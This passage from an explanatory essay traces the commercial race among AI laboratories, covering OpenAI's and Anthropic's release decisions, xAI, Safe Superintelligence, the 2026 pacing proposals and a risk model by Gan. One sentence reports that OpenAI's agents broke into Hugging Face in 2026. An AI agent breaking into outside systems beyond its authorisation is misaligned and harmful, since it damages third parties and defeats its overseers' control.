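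This is much better evidence of a corporate AI race than anything from 2015. Competition from the laboratory whose founders had wanted a safer alternative to Google led Google to release a product it had been holding back, and people inside the firm objected.

OpenAI also worried about its competitors. The New York Times reported that its managers hurried ChatGPT out partly because they feared that another company would release a chatbot first. Before launching GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI asked expert forecasters how the release might accelerate competition. They advised that waiting a further six months and announcing the model more quietly would reduce the danger. OpenAI published this advice with the model, which it released without the further wait.

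The long-run effect of this is harder to judge. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, several laboratories had working chatbots by 2022, and somebody would probably have released a popular one before long. OpenAI probably brought the public contest forward by between a few months and a few years, but nobody can measure it.

There is little evidence that OpenAI slowed the race. It delayed some of its own work, but its competitors carried on. It held back the full GPT-2 for nine months and tested GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it. In 2026 it paused parts of its most advanced work after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

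OpenAI did more to change the direction of the competition. With DeepMind, it had developed a method of training on people's judgements that became the usual way to make a language model follow instructions. Its example may also have pushed its rivals into cooperating. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that Hassabis had created the Partnership on AI "to steal OpenAI's thunder", though Brockman was a competitor guessing at a motive. OpenAI was less successful at directing resources towards safety. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

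### Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Their argument was similar to the one Altman made in May 2015. If powerful AI was coming anyway, they wanted laboratories that cared about safety to be among the leaders, partly because only a leader could study the most capable models and influence how others behaved.

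Anthropic also tried restraint. It had the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. ChatGPT came out that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner praised the delay in a Georgetown University report that October, contrasting it with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to have set off. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, and Altman objected to the passage. The delay probably put Anthropic at a considerable disadvantage, but it postponed public competition by only a few months.

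In a 2023 pitch to investors obtained by TechCrunch, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Amazon and Google became two of its largest investors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and a trust whose members own no shares in the company can appoint a majority of its directors. Its founders had learned from OpenAI's difficulties with its legal form, but they needed the same chips and much the same backers as OpenAI.

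Musk founded xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a six-month pause. He argued that an AI built to be as curious as possible would find people too interesting to harm, but this was a hope, without a method for making the system behave that way. When OpenAI defended its own restructuring in 2025, it named xAI as another laboratory that had chosen to be a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported that August that xAI had quietly given up this status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

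Sutskever's version departs furthest from OpenAI's. In June 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, and they announced that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. This plan removes the pressure to ship chatbots early, but the company still needs money. By April 2025 investors including Alphabet had valued it at $32 billion, although it had no product, and they presumably expect a return. Competitors also cannot see whether a laboratory that works in private is being careful. Sutskever has since said that he might release something earlier, because people may need to see powerful AI to prepare for it.

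### The proposals of 2026 to pace development

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that the industry coordinate its speed, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match that step, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. All three men had founded a laboratory on the theory that it would be more careful than the leader, and they were now asking for industry-wide pacing, which no single laboratory could provide.

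The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. In it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four levels of safety checks, including audits. Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast anyone develops AI, so each laboratory still gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

Audits could still make the firms spend more on safety, and Gan's model gives some idea of how much that would help. Its laboratories start by using 5% of their computing power for safety research. If a rule forced all of them to use 25%, the chance of catastrophe in the main scenario would fall from 75% to about 54%. A common limit on speed would reduce the risk far more. Most of the pressure to hurry comes from the commercial prize for arriving first. Ending that contest would remove more than nine-tenths of the difference in risk between racing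 and coordinating, although the share is smaller if the danger is lower to begin with.

The same model partly supports OpenAI's abandoned policy of openness. If every laboratory published every advance immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow down to the pace that is best for them jointly. Gan does not expect this to happen, because firms publish late, withhold some results and have rivals abroad. A single open laboratory among closed ones, as OpenAI would have been, gets none of this benefit.

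Going public would make a voluntary slowdown harder for the laboratories to keep up, because they would have to report their growth to shareholders every quarter. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, when investors valued it at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. It later delayed the listing. In early November Brockman said he thought the company would be ready in 2027 and that it was increasing its sales to businesses in competition with Anthropic, as Reuters' *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026) reports. Anthropic was likely to go public before the end of the year.
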